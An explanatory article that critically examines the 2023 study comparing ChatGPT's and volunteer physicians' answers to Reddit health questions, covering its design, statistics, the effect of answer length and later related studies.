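# Chatbot versus physician answers to patient questions posted on a public forum

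## What the 2023 study compared, and how

In April 2023, *JAMA Internal Medicine* published a study that compared physicians' answers to 195 health questions with answers from ChatGPT, a chatbot OpenAI had released five months earlier. The physicians had written theirs as volunteers on a public internet forum. Clinicians read the two answers to each question side by side, without knowing which was which, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgments.

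In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) wanted to know whether a general-purpose chatbot, not built for medicine, could answer patients with sound information and a decent bedside manner. They thought such a chatbot could help answer the messages patients send their own doctors, which had become far more numerous.

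### Why the questions came from Reddit

Many health systems let patients write to their clinicians through an online portal. The messages arrive in an inbox inside the electronic health record, the software clinicians also use to keep notes and order tests. Holmgren and colleagues, whose abstract Stanford Health Care reproduces, found that patient messages rose to 157% of their pre-pandemic average during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that each additional message was associated with 2.32 more minutes a day in the record. Robeznieks (2025), in *Phone calls stable, but patient portal messages keep piling up*, reports on a later analysis of more than 280,700 outpatient physicians in the United States. Primary care physicians were getting about 10 requests for medical advice a week at the end of 2019 and 16 in March 2020. Telephone calls also jumped but then levelled off, while messages stayed well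 above their earlier level.

Ayers and colleagues linked this messaging load to burnout, noting that 62% of physicians were reporting at least one symptom, and considered the usual remedies inadequate. Clinics can limit notifications, charge for replies or hand the inbox to staff with less training, but each of these can leave patients worse off. For example, patients wrote less when they learned they might be billed for messaging. A chatbot that could draft a good answer looked like a way to relieve clinicians without discouraging patients from writing.

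Real patient messages were the obvious material for a test, but privacy law made them hard to use. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts how American hospitals and their contractors share identifiable patient information. ChatGPT did not comply with it in late 2022, although OpenAI (2026) now sells healthcare organisations a version with a contract that supports HIPAA-compliant use. The researchers could have removed identifying details from the messages, but they feared that this would change the questions and therefore the chatbot's answers. They also wanted data that other researchers could obtain and check, and they wanted it soon, because the press was reporting that some physicians had already begun using chatbots in their practices.

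The study used questions from a public forum in place of messages patients send to their clinics. This substitution is the main limitation identified in the paper, and anything the result might imply about real patient messages depends on how well the forum represents them.

### How r/AskDocs works

Reddit is a discussion website made up of more than 100,000 topic forums, or subreddits. People have posted medical questions on one of them, r/AskDocs, since July 2013. Ayers and colleagues report that it has about 474,000 members. In *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*, Snell, Westhoff and colleagues (2025) gathered just over a million posts from the forum's founding to October 2022, the month the 2023 study sampled.

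A post usually opens with a short profile of the patient, because the forum's rules ask for one. *MedRedQA for Medical Consumer Question Answering* (Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 51,000 questions and physicians' answers from the forum. In one example, a 32-year-old woman with a week of traveller's diarrhoea and no doctor within reach listed her height, weight, race and stomach-acid medicine before she described the complaint. The physician who replied thought the case sounded mild, named two remedies, said which symptoms would justify medicine and linked to some guidelines. Physicians' comments are normally short, averaging about 51 tokens (words or pieces of words), slightly fewer than laypeople's.

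Anyone may answer a question, but a label beside the username, which Reddit users call "flair", identifies doctors. Moderators grant it after seeing proof of credentials. Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020) described the check in *Examining Peer-to-Peer and Patient-Provider Interactions on a Social Media Community*, an earlier study of the forum that Ayers also co-wrote. As of January 2020 the moderators accepted a medical ID, a diploma or some other form of verification. They did not keep rechecking credentials afterwards, and they let physicians word their own labels, so a dermatologist could appear as a dermatologist or simply as a physician. Reddit's director of health, Jessica Calef, described somewhat stricter checks on the site's health forums in general. According to Fierce Healthcare's *SXSW26* (2026), she said that providers who deal with patients typically have to show moderators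 their medical licence and are removed if it is invalid. The label is therefore decent evidence that a doctor wrote the reply, but weaker evidence of the doctor's specialty or of whether the doctor still practises.

Replies from physicians are also scarce. Nobles and colleagues collected 190,974 posts from July 2013 to December 2018 and found that physicians had answered about 11% of them. Just 356 physicians wrote all 83,180 physician comments. By design, the 2023 study drew its random sample from questions that a physician had answered, rather than from all questions posted. If the earlier pattern still held in 2022, the sampled questions came from a small minority of posts, the ones a doctor had felt able or inclined to answer.

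### The procedure

Ayers and colleagues aimed for 200 exchanges, each made up of one member's question and one physician's answer. They chose that number using a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A study with too few cases may miss a real difference, and small differences take many more cases to detect than large ones. The researchers wanted 80% power to detect a gap of ten percentage points between physician and chatbot, 45% against 55%.

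The 2023 study did not name the statistical test behind its sample-size calculation. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, lists the test among the details a reader needs to reproduce such a calculation, though the guide did not bind this study, which was not a randomised trial. The omission matters in principle because the required sample depends on the comparison being tested. By the standard formula, about 195 judgments are enough to distinguish 55% from a fixed benchmark of 45%, but distinguishing 55% from an even split takes nearly 800. In practice, the preference for the chatbot was so lopsided that a sample based on either assumption would have been large enough.

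The final sample held 195 exchanges from October 2022. The researchers left out answers by nurses, other health professionals and laypeople because they expected physicians' answers to be generally better and wanted the harder comparison. Thirteen questions had replies from two physicians. The researchers kept only the first reply, and found that including the second barely changed the results. ChatGPT was not released to the public until 30 November 2022, so none of these physicians could have used it to write a reply.

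On 22 and 23 December 2022, the researchers pasted the title and full text of each question into a new ChatGPT session so that no question could influence the answer to another. ChatGPT was then running on the language model GPT-3.5. The researchers gave it no instructions on length or tone, so its answers reflected its default style. The physicians had no instructions from the researchers either. They had written their answers about two months earlier and had no reason to expect that anyone would score them for empathy.

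The researchers then blinded the graders who scored the replies, meaning they hid which reply came from the chatbot, so that enthusiasm for AI or distrust of it would not bias the scores. They deleted phrases that revealed the source, such as a statement that the writer was an artificial intelligence. They put the two replies in random order and labelled them "response 1" and "response 2".

Blinding hides who wrote each reply from the graders, but it doesn't remove confounds, which are other differences between the two sets of replies that could explain the scores. The most obvious possible confound is length. The chatbot's replies were much longer than the physicians', and graders could see that without knowing who wrote them.

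Five licensed clinicians, all coauthors of the article, graded the replies. Each exchange received scores from three of them, which produced the 585 judgments. Their fields were paediatrics, geriatrics, internal medicine, oncology, infectious disease and preventive medicine. Their instructions were to read the patient's entire question and both replies before scoring anything.

The graders first chose which response was better, with no option to call a tie. They then rated "the quality of information provided" in each response on a five-label scale from very poor to very good, and "the empathy or bedside manner provided" on another from not empathetic to very empathetic. The labels were converted to numbers from 1 to 5, and each response's quality and empathy scores were the averages of the three graders' ratings.

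The study had no answer key. The researchers likened the task to judging figure skating, where no true score exists and the average of several judges' scores is used instead. The design was cross-sectional, comparing texts at a single point in time, and the outcome was clinicians' opinion of those texts. The researchers did not follow up with the people who had asked the questions, so the study did not measure whether patients understood an answer, acted on it or got better.

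### One exchange

The paper includes a handful of exchanges, with the questions summarized to protect the people who posted them. In one, a person who had splashed bleach into an eye, which was now irritated and dry, asked about the risk of going blind.

The volunteer physician answered in three sentences, about thirty words. The physician said that it sounded like the person would be fine and that an eye needs flushing any time a chemical or foreign body gets into it. The physician also suggested Poison Control as an option and gave the telephone number.

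The chatbot's reply was a little over 200 words long. It began with an expression of sympathy, then explained how to rinse the eye by holding it open and letting a gentle stream of water run from the inner corner to the outer for at least 15 minutes, or by using saline or artificial tears if there was no water. It then listed reasons to seek medical attention at once, including significant pain, redness and changes in vision. For an eye that was merely irritated and dry, it suggested artificial tears or a lubricating ointment at home. It did not answer the patient's question until the last paragraph, which said that blindness was unlikely.

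All three graders preferred the chatbot's reply. Its quality score was 4.00 against the physician's 3.33, and its empathy score 4.67 against 2.33.

Both replies advise rinsing the eye and say that loss of sight is unlikely. The chatbot's longer reply also explains how to rinse, for how long, and when to get help, which would be useful to a person with bleach in one eye. The physician's shorter reply answers the question first and gives the number of a service that handles such cases, which the chatbot's reply does not. A clinician could reasonably prefer the chatbot's reply for its content alone. But it is also about seven times as long and opens with kind words, and a vote for "response 2" does not show whether the clinician chose it for its content, length or tone.

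### What the authors concluded

Ayers and colleagues concluded only that chatbots might draft replies to patients' messages, which physicians or support staff would then edit. They thought this would fit how clinics already work, since many teams rely on canned responses or have support staff write a first version. The time saved could go to harder tasks, and staff might improve their own writing by revising the drafts. They said nobody yet knew how chatbots would perform in a clinical setting, and they called for randomised trials to measure, among other things, whether drafting relieved burnout. Several health systems have since tried using chatbots to draft replies.

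The researchers did not conclude that chatbots should replace physicians, although the title of the press release from the university's Qualcomm Institute, *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*, could give that impression. In the release, Adam Poliak, a computer scientist and the second author, said that "the ultimate solution isn't throwing your doctor out altogether" and recommended a physician who uses ChatGPT. Christopher Longhurst, another coauthor and the chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, spoke of drafts "for review by clinicians" and said that his health system was already starting on them.

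The graders compared finished chatbot answers with finished physician answers. They saw no chatbot drafts that a physician had corrected, and nobody timed how long correcting would take, so the experiment did not test even the modest proposal that physicians edit chatbot drafts. The questions came without a medical record or a prior relationship with the doctor, and they left out much of what fills a physician's inbox, such as refill requests, appointments and questions about the patient's own test results. Ayers and colleagues acknowledged these limits in the article and wrote that they had not evaluated how an AI assistant would help clinicians answer patients.

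## How the scores were computed and what they show

ChatGPT's replies won 78.6% of the votes and received higher average scores than the physicians' for both quality and empathy. These are the main results that Ayers and colleagues reported, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the sample. If the researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

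| | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forced choices won | 78.6% (75.0–81.8) | 21.4% |
| Average quality score, 1 to 5 | 4.13 (4.05–4.20) | 3.26 (3.15–3.37) |
| Good or very good quality (4 or more) | 78.5% (72.3–84.1) | 22.1% (16.4–28.2) |
| Less than acceptable quality (under 3) | 2.6% (0.5–5.1) | 27.2% (21.0–33.3) |
| Average empathy score, 1 to 5 | 3.65 (3.55–3.75) | 2.15 (2.03–2.27) |
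| Empathetic or very empathetic (4 or more) | 45.1% (38.5–51.8) | 4.6% (2.1–7.7) |
| Empathy score under 3 | 14.9% (9.7–20.0) | 80.5% (74.4–85.6) |

The 78.6% is a share of votes, with 460 for the chatbot and 125 for the physicians. That is about 3.7 to 1, which the article rounds to 4 to 1. Only five clinicians voted, so the figure does not mean that 78.6% of clinicians preferred the chatbot.

On the graders' quality scale, where 3 meant "acceptable" and 4 meant "good", physicians' replies averaged a little above acceptable and the chatbot's a little above good. On the empathy scale, physicians' replies averaged just above "slightly empathetic" (2), while the chatbot's averaged between "moderately empathetic" (3) and "empathetic" (4). The chatbot's average was higher by a little less than one point on quality and by one and a half points on empathy.

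Ayers and colleagues also described the physicians' averages as 21% lower for quality and 41% lower for empathy. These percentages depend on the arbitrary decision to number the labels from 1. If the researchers had numbered them from 0 to 4, the same judgments would have put the physicians 28% lower for quality and 57% lower for empathy. The gaps in points, 0.87 and 1.50, are the same under either numbering.

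### Where "3.6 times" and "9.8 times" come from

The abstract also reports the results as ratios. The chatbot's replies were rated good or very good 3.6 times as often as the physicians' replies, and empathetic or very empathetic 9.8 times as often.

The researchers got these figures by counting the replies whose average score was at least 4. For quality, the percentages correspond to 153 of the chatbot's 195 replies and 43 of the physicians', a ratio of 3.6. For empathy, the counts are 88 and 9, a ratio of 9.8.

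With a cut-off, a small difference in ratings can decide whether a reply counts as good. If two graders rated a reply "good" and the third rated it "acceptable", its average was 3.67 and it did not count as good. If the third grader had also rated it "good", it would have been in the same category as a reply that all three rated "very good".

The ratio also depends heavily on the cut-off. If the researchers had counted replies of at least acceptable quality, with an average score of 3 or more, the chatbot would have had 97.4% and the physicians 72.8%, a ratio of only 1.3. The article also reports the replies that fell short of acceptable, and the physicians had 10.6 times as many of those. Both ratios come from the same two sets of quality scores as the 3.6 ratio.

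The empathy ratio is so large because a score of 4 was nearly two points above the physicians' average but only about a third of a point above the chatbot's, so few physician replies reached it. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator, the physicians' share, is so small. The confidence interval for that share runs from 2.1% to 7.7%, so with the chatbot's share held at 45.1%, the ratio could be anywhere from about 6 to more than 20.

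Averaging the graders' ratings before applying the cut-off also affects the percentage of replies counted as empathetic. *Physician Versus Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Web-Based Questions*, which used questions from autistic patients in China, found an average empathy score of 3.64 for ChatGPT, almost the same as in the 2023 study. But 62% of ChatGPT's scores were 4 or higher, compared with 45% in the 2023 study. The Chinese researchers apparently counted each grader's rating separately. If only one of three graders finds a reply empathetic, that rating still counts towards the percentage under this method, whereas the average of the three usually falls below the cut-off.

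The standardized mean difference, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores, is a better measure of the gap and needs no cut-off. The meta-analysis *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) pooled the results of 13 studies. It gives a standardized mean difference of 1.91 for empathy in the 2023 study, compared with an average of 0.87 across the 13. Only one of the 13 had a larger gap than the 2023 study. By the same method, the published intervals imply a difference of about 1.3 for quality.

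These differences are large by the usual standard in psychology, which sets the threshold at 0.8. Howcroft and colleagues converted their pooled figure into a 73% chance that a chatbot's reply would seem more empathetic than a practitioner's. The same conversion gives about 91% for the 2023 study, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. However, "9.8 times" does not mean that the chatbot was nearly ten times as empathetic.

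### A mislabelled threshold

The article reports that 80.5% of the physicians' replies were "less than slightly empathetic", against 14.9% of the chatbot's. These are the percentages of replies that scored under 3, but on the study's scale 2 means "slightly empathetic" and 3 means "moderately empathetic". The correct description is "less than moderately empathetic".

The wrong label makes the physicians seem less empathetic than the graders judged them to be. Their average of 2.15 is just above "slightly empathetic", and a reply that all three graders called slightly empathetic would be labeled as below that level. Of the six physician replies whose scores the article prints, all scored under 3 for empathy, but only two scored under 2. The matching label for quality is correct, because a quality score of 3 means "acceptable".

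### How certain the preference is

The published interval for the 78.6% preference is 75.0% to 81.8%. The textbook margin for a percentage from independent judgments gives nearly the same range:

1.96 × √(0.786 × 0.214 / 585) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points either way.

However, the 585 judgments were not independent. They came in groups of three, one for each question. If a physician had written an unusually good answer, all three graders were more likely to vote for it. Statisticians call such groups clusters, and ignoring them generally makes confidence intervals too narrow. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains this for surveys that recruit several patients from each clinic. If everyone in a cluster were identical, measuring more than one of them would add no information.

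The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula as 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of judgments per question (3 here) and ρ (rho) is the correlation between judgments of the same question. ρ is 0 if those judgments are no more alike than judgments of different questions, and 1 if the three graders always agree.

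The article does not report ρ for the votes, so this illustration uses 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, which means the 585 judgments carry about as much information as 366 independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 1.6, from 3.3 points to 4.2, and the interval becomes roughly 74% to 83%. If ρ were 1, the judgments would be equivalent to 195 independent ones, with a margin of 5.8 points and an interval of about 73% to 84%. Both intervals are well above 50%, so the preference remains clear after the correction.

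For quality and empathy, the researchers dealt with this problem by first averaging the three graders' scores into one score per reply. They then compared these averages using t tests. A t value is the gap between two averages divided by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. Values beyond about 2 normally count as statistically significant. The t values were 13.3 for quality and 18.9 for empathy.

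These calculations all account for chance in the choice of questions, but not in the choice of graders. The same five people supplied all the judgments, and five others might have had different tastes.

A significance test can be misleading when the same graders score many items, much as it can when questions have several judgments each. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons of AI models using real ratings from large groups of people. In one dataset, 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. When the researchers treated each conversation's raters as unrelated to the raters of the other conversations, one typical comparison had a p-value of 0.019. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there were really no difference.) The p-value rose to 0.045 when they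 accounted for the same people rating many conversations.

With five graders, there is no good way to make this correction. The standard methods need many clusters, and *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, puts the customary minimum at about 50. The alternative is to treat the five graders as a fixed panel and claim only that the scores describe what this panel judges, not what any capable rater would judge. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate language learners, limits the claims about its own raters in the same way.

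One or two eccentric graders could not have produced the result alone. Assuming the five split the work evenly, with 117 judgments each, if one had always chosen the chatbot, the other four would still have preferred it in 73% of their judgments. If two had always chosen it, the remaining three would have preferred it in 64%. But this calculation can't rule out that all five shared a preference other readers lack, such as one for thorough answers.

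Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, recruited 1,454 American adults online to rate the original replies to 65 of the questions. Each participant read one reply and imagined being the patient. The chatbot again scored higher on empathy, 3.25 to 2.60, but the gap was much smaller than the 1.50 points in the 2023 study. The chatbot's lead therefore did not depend on the original five graders. The size of the lead may have, but the gap could also be smaller because each new participant read only one reply.

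### When the vote and the ratings disagree

In two of the six published exchanges, the reply with the higher scores did not straightforwardly win the vote.

In the first, a runner who had hit their head on a metal bar and had a lump, a headache and a sore neck asked whether to see a doctor. The physician listed eight warning signs, such as vomiting, confusion and limb weakness, and said to rush to the emergency room if any developed in the next 24 hours. The chatbot advised getting a medical evaluation in any case, explained concussion, gave its own list of warning signs and recommended rest. The physician's reply scored higher for quality, 4.67 against 4.33, but all three graders preferred the chatbot's, which scored 4.67 for empathy against 2.33.

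From these averages, the three graders' quality ratings add up to 14 for the physician and 13 for the chatbot, so at least one grader must have rated the physician's information higher and still voted for the chatbot. That grader evidently did not vote on the quality of information alone. Empathy is the obvious explanation, although length, organisation or the advice to be evaluated could also have influenced the vote.

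The second exchange had the opposite result. Someone with a cough that had lasted three to four weeks asked whether it might damage their lungs. The physician suggested a few days of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant, and said the cough mostly needed time. The physician also said the person might have mild asthma, which an inhaler might help. The chatbot recommended seeing a health care provider and suggested fluids, a humidifier and cough medicine. The chatbot's answer scored higher on both scales, 4.00 against 3.67 for quality and 3.00 against 2.67 for empathy, but only one of the three graders preferred it.

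The chatbot can have the higher average score and still lose the vote without any grader being inconsistent. Suppose three graders gave the chatbot 5, 4 and 3 for quality and the physician 3, 4 and 4. The chatbot has the higher average because the first grader liked it much more. The third grader preferred the physician, and the second rated the two equally but had to choose one. If the second chose the physician, the physician would win the vote two to one. This can happen because a vote counts every preference equally, however slight, while one strong preference can outweigh two mild ones in an average.

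Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found similar disagreements in *Peering Through Preferences*, where people rated individual language model replies from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of them. The choices and ratings disagreed in about 60% of 500 comparisons. Most of these mismatches involved a tie under one method but not the other, and the chatbot-physician study did not allow ties in its vote. In 14% of the comparisons, people rated one reply higher but chose the other. Mismatches tended to occur when people saw the two replies as close in quality. They were probably less common in the chatbot-physician study, where the average gaps were wide, but six published exchanges are too few to tell.

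Ratings and direct comparisons are both worth collecting. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that ratings are inefficient for ordering closely matched items, and that direct comparisons do this better. But irrelevant features may influence comparisons more. According to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of AI models as judges, biases toward longer answers and toward answers in a particular position are more likely to appear when a judge compares two answers than when it scores one.

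The vote is also hard to interpret because the question did not define "better". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study comparing physician and AI chatbot responses*, Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, called this "rather vague" and said that evaluations in her field ask about separate aspects of a text as well as an overall score. The 2023 study asked about two aspects, but each grader decided how much those aspects counted in the vote. The 78.6% figure therefore measures overall appeal to these graders, and an unknown part of that appeal was tone.

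### Quality, empathy and the halo effect

Separate scores for quality and empathy would help to distinguish substance from tone if the graders kept the two apart. The evidence on whether they did is the correlation between the scores, which was 0.59 across the physicians' replies and 0.32 across the chatbot's. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that the scores rise together in a perfect straight line. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other, which was about 35% for the physicians and 10% for the chatbot.

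One possible cause is a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of particular qualities. A grader who liked a reply because it opened with "I'm sorry to hear that" might rate its medical information more highly than the same information without the opening. The information in a curt reply could likewise be rated too low. The order of the questions might have made this worse, because graders chose the better reply before rating either one and may have adjusted their ratings to fit the choice.

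The correlations do not prove that this happened. A physician who takes care over an answer may well write one that is both more informative and kinder, and a grader who notices both is being accurate. *Exploring the relationships between first impressions and MMI ratings*, a study of interview scores, distinguishes this kind of valid halo from invalid halo. The chatbot's lower correlation also does not show that graders judged its replies more carefully. Its quality scores were bunched more tightly, mostly at 4 or above, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation.

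Graders distinguished quality from empathy in some of the published scores, so a halo effect, if there was one, did not determine every rating. The physician who answered the head-injury question received nearly full marks for quality and a low score for empathy. On a question about a lump on the penis, the chatbot scored a perfect 5.00 for quality but only 3.33 for empathy.

The halo effect could still have been large enough to matter. Among the physicians' replies, one extra point of empathy went with roughly half a point of extra quality, judging from the correlation and the spreads implied by the published intervals. If the halo effect caused that entire relationship, the chatbot's 1.50-point lead in empathy would produce a lead of about 0.8 points in quality, nearly all of the 0.87 observed. The same calculation with the weaker relationship among the chatbot's replies gives a lead of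 less than 0.4 points. Both figures assume that no reply was really both kinder and more informative, so they are better treated as rough upper limits than as estimates.

Later ratings by laypeople give some support to this possibility. Ruben and colleagues found that scores for quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern as empathy scores. They also told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had. The chatbot's replies averaged 3.94 for quality when participants believed a chatbot had written them and 4.19 when they believed a physician had. The information was the same in both cases, so something else affected the quality score.

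A direct test would have one group of graders score only quality and another only empathy, so that no grader's impression of one could affect their rating of the other. Any drop in the correlation would indicate how much halo there had been. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried something similar with AI models that graded student essays. Asking for each sub-score in a separate request, instead of all at once, roughly halved the halo. Alternatively, researchers could delete the sympathetic sentences from the chatbot's replies, leave the medical content alone and have new graders score the quality again.

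## Whether longer answers explain the preference

In the 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, the volunteer physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211, about four times as many. The middle half of the physicians' replies ran from 17 to 62 words, and the middle half of the chatbot's ran from 168 to 245. The patients' questions averaged 180 words, so the physicians typically wrote much less than the patient had, and the chatbot slightly more.

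Length could have helped the chatbot in two ways. Graders may have taken a long reply as a sign of care or thoroughness whatever it contained, a bias that also affects the human ratings used to train chatbots. Length would then be a confound, and part of the chatbot's lead would not reflect better answers. But a longer reply also has room for more warnings, explanations and reassurance. If graders valued those, correcting for length would remove a real advantage along with the bias.

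In one published exchange, the chatbot's reply contained both useful content and padding. A person had noticed blood after a bowel movement, painful swelling and a bad smell. The physician replied in 17 words that it could be an infected pilonidal cyst (a pocket of hair and skin near the tailbone) and that the person should see a primary care provider or go to urgent care. The chatbot wrote about 245 words. It explained haemorrhoids, anal fissures and infections, and suggested a cold pack. It also repeated its advice to see a health care provider in nearly identical sentences, and it never named the pilonidal cyst. Two of the three graders preferred the chatbot's reply, which scored 4.00 for quality against the physician's 3.00.

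To tell whether graders preferred the chatbot's answers for their length or their content, researchers would need to vary the two separately. They could pad a physician's reply with repetition and generalities that add no advice or sympathy. If graders scored the padded version higher, they would be rewarding length itself. Researchers could also condense a chatbot's reply to the physician's length while keeping every fact, and measure how much of the chatbot's lead remained.

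Asking a chatbot for a short answer is a weaker test, because the chatbot has to leave something out and a lower score may reflect the missing content. Comparing replies that happen to differ in length is weaker still, since they usually differ in other ways too. Studies of patient questions have mostly used these two methods.

### The 2023 study's own check

Ayers and colleagues repeated their comparison using only the longer physician replies. They said they did this because patients may write longer questions to their own clinics than to a forum, but the results also help assess whether answer length confounded the comparison.

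When the physician's reply was longer than the median, graders preferred the chatbot in 71.4% of judgments (95% confidence interval 66.3–76.9), compared with 78.6% overall. When the physician's reply was in the longest quarter, they preferred the chatbot in 62.0% (54.0–69.3). Longer physician replies also scored higher for quality and empathy, though significantly below the chatbot's replies.

Physicians did better when their replies were longer, but most of the gain came from the longest quarter of replies. The chatbot won 78.6% of all judgments and 71.4% in the longer half, so it must have won about 86% in the shorter half. The longer half includes the longest quarter, so by the same arithmetic the chatbot won about 81% in the quarter just above the median. The physicians' share of the vote was therefore about 14% in the shorter half, 19% in the next quarter and 38% in the longest quarter.

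Even the longest quarter of the physicians' replies were mostly much shorter than the chatbot's. A reply of about 62 words, less than a third of the chatbot's average, was long enough to fall in that quarter. Since the physicians' replies averaged 52 words overall, the longest quarter could have averaged at most about 174, and only if the shortest quarter had no words and every reply in the middle two quarters had 17. If the other three quarters averaged a more realistic 10, 25 and 47 words, the longest would have averaged about 126.

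A few physicians wrote as much as the chatbot. Ruben and colleagues print one such reply from the 2023 study, to a 28-year-old worried about a possible narrowing of the aorta. It is about 300 words long, compared with about 260 for the chatbot's. But Ayers and colleagues did not report a separate result for pairs of similar length, so their check does not show how the replies would have compared if both sides had written the same amount.

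The 62.0% figure is also fairly uncertain because it comes from only a quarter of the sample, about 49 questions or 147 judgments. With the same illustrative correction for clustering as before, the interval widens to roughly 52% to 72%. Graders probably still preferred the chatbot, but the preference may have been slight.

The long physician replies may also have differed from the short ones in ways other than length. A physician who writes 200 words to a stranger may know more about the problem, care more about the person or have picked a question that is easier to answer fully. Any of these could raise the scores, so the check may exaggerate the effect of length. It may also understate the effect, because the chatbot's replies were still much longer than the physicians' replies. The published figures do not show which error is larger.

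Ayers and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations that graders may have mistaken the extra length of the chatbot's answers for empathy.

### Cancer questions with a word limit

A year later, in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024) tried to match the length of chatbot answers to that of physicians' answers. They randomly sampled 200 cancer questions posted on r/AskDocs between January 2018 and May 2023, each with a verified physician's reply. The physicians' replies averaged 125 words. The researchers gave every question to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4, and to Anthropic's Claude, and told each chatbot to keep to that average.

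Six attending physicians graded the replies without knowing who wrote them. Two specialised in radiation oncology, two in medical oncology and two in palliative and supportive care. The six worked in two teams of three, and each reply's score was the average of three ratings from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).

| | Average words | Quality | Lead over physicians | Empathy | Lead over physicians |
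|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | – | 2.43 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 0.25 | 3.17 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 0.52 | 3.28 | 0.85 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 0.56 | 3.62 | 1.19 |

GPT-3.5 gives the closest comparison with the 2023 study, which also used it. That study set no word limit, and the chatbot led by 0.87 points for quality and 1.50 for empathy. Under the limit it led by 0.25 and 0.74, so the quality gap was less than a third as large and the empathy gap about half as large. Standardized mean differences, estimated from the published intervals, were also smaller under the limit, at about 0.4 instead of 1.3 for quality and about 1.15 instead of 1.9 for empathy. The lead in empathy is still large by the usual standard.

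Length may not explain the whole reduction, because much else changed between the two studies. In the cancer study, the questions were about cancer, different physicians answered them, specialists in cancer care graded the answers, and the empathy scale had different labels. The physicians wrote more than twice as much as those in the 2023 study but scored lower for quality, 3.00 against 3.26. The graders may have been stricter, the questions harder or the answers worse, and any of these could also have changed the gap between chatbot and physician.

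Comparisons within the cancer study avoid this problem. GPT-4's replies averaged four words longer than GPT-3.5's, yet its lead in quality was twice as large. The same graders scored both models on the same questions, so something other than length must have produced the difference. Claude's replies averaged 58 words longer than GPT-4's and scored 0.04 points higher for quality and 0.34 higher for empathy. This is only weak evidence that the extra words improved Claude's tone more than its information, because the two models differ in more than length.

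The graders also rated medical accuracy, completeness and focus separately. With a limit on length, GPT-3.5's largest lead over the volunteer physicians was in completeness, 3.21 to 2.89. Its lead in medical accuracy, 3.31 to 3.16, was not statistically significant, but GPT-4's lead, 3.57 to 3.16, was.

Claude's replies are a poor test of length matching because they routinely ran 60 to 70 words over the limit, which Chen and colleagues acknowledged might be a confound. Claude was the only chatbot whose replies were much longer than the physicians', and it also outscored them by the widest margins in the study. The main scores in the abstract are nevertheless Claude's, and the summary beside the abstract describes the results as coming "after controlling for response length".

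Even for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers matched average lengths rather than the lengths of individual replies. The confidence intervals for the word counts imply a standard deviation of at least 80 words for the physicians' replies and no more than about 22 for GPT-3.5's. With so much spread around an average of 125 words, most physician replies were probably shorter than that, and a few very long ones raised the average. GPT-3.5 nearly always wrote close to 136 words, so its reply was probably still the longer one in a typical pair.

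The variation in the physicians' reply lengths would not matter if every additional word raised a score by the same amount, because the long and short replies would cancel out. But going from 20 words to 60 probably helps a reply more than going from 260 to 300. If so, the physicians' short replies lowered their average score more than their long replies raised it. In this study, longer replies did score higher for quality among the physicians, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for empathy among the physicians and Claude.

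The abstract and the methods also describe the physicians differently. The abstract refers to "responses by 6 verified oncologists", while the methods describe replies from verified physicians on the forum and mention no specialty. The methods are more believable, because the researchers drew the questions at random from more than five years of posts, and six people are unlikely to have answered them all. The figure in the abstract may come from the number of graders, which was also six. Howcroft and colleagues nevertheless list the comparison group as oncologists in their review. The physicians whom the chatbots outscored were probably whichever forum doctors happened to answer a cancer question.

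### Short replies to real patient messages

Two other teams used messages that patients had sent to clinics and asked a chatbot to be brief. *Comparing Provider and ChatGPT Responses to Breast Reconstruction Patient Questions* (Soroudi, Gozali and colleagues, 2024) used ten questions from electronic health records. Plastic surgeons and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners, answered them. The researchers also asked two versions of ChatGPT for both brief and full replies. Two plastic surgeons graded accuracy, and medical students graded empathy.

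ChatGPT's replies averaged 2.9 for empathy, compared with 2.0 for the clinicians'. Howcroft and colleagues reported that the full replies scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians' but the brief ones did not (p = 0.125). For accuracy, the brief replies averaged 4.6 and the clinicians' 4.3, a difference that was not significant. Brevity may therefore have removed ChatGPT's clear lead in empathy without making its replies less accurate.

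Ten questions are too few to show that the two sides were equal, though. A non-significant result means only that the data could not rule out equality. Howcroft and colleagues calculated a standardized mean difference of 0.83 for GPT-4's empathy in this study, with an interval from −0.09 to 1.75. That range runs from no lead to one nearly as large as in the 2023 study.

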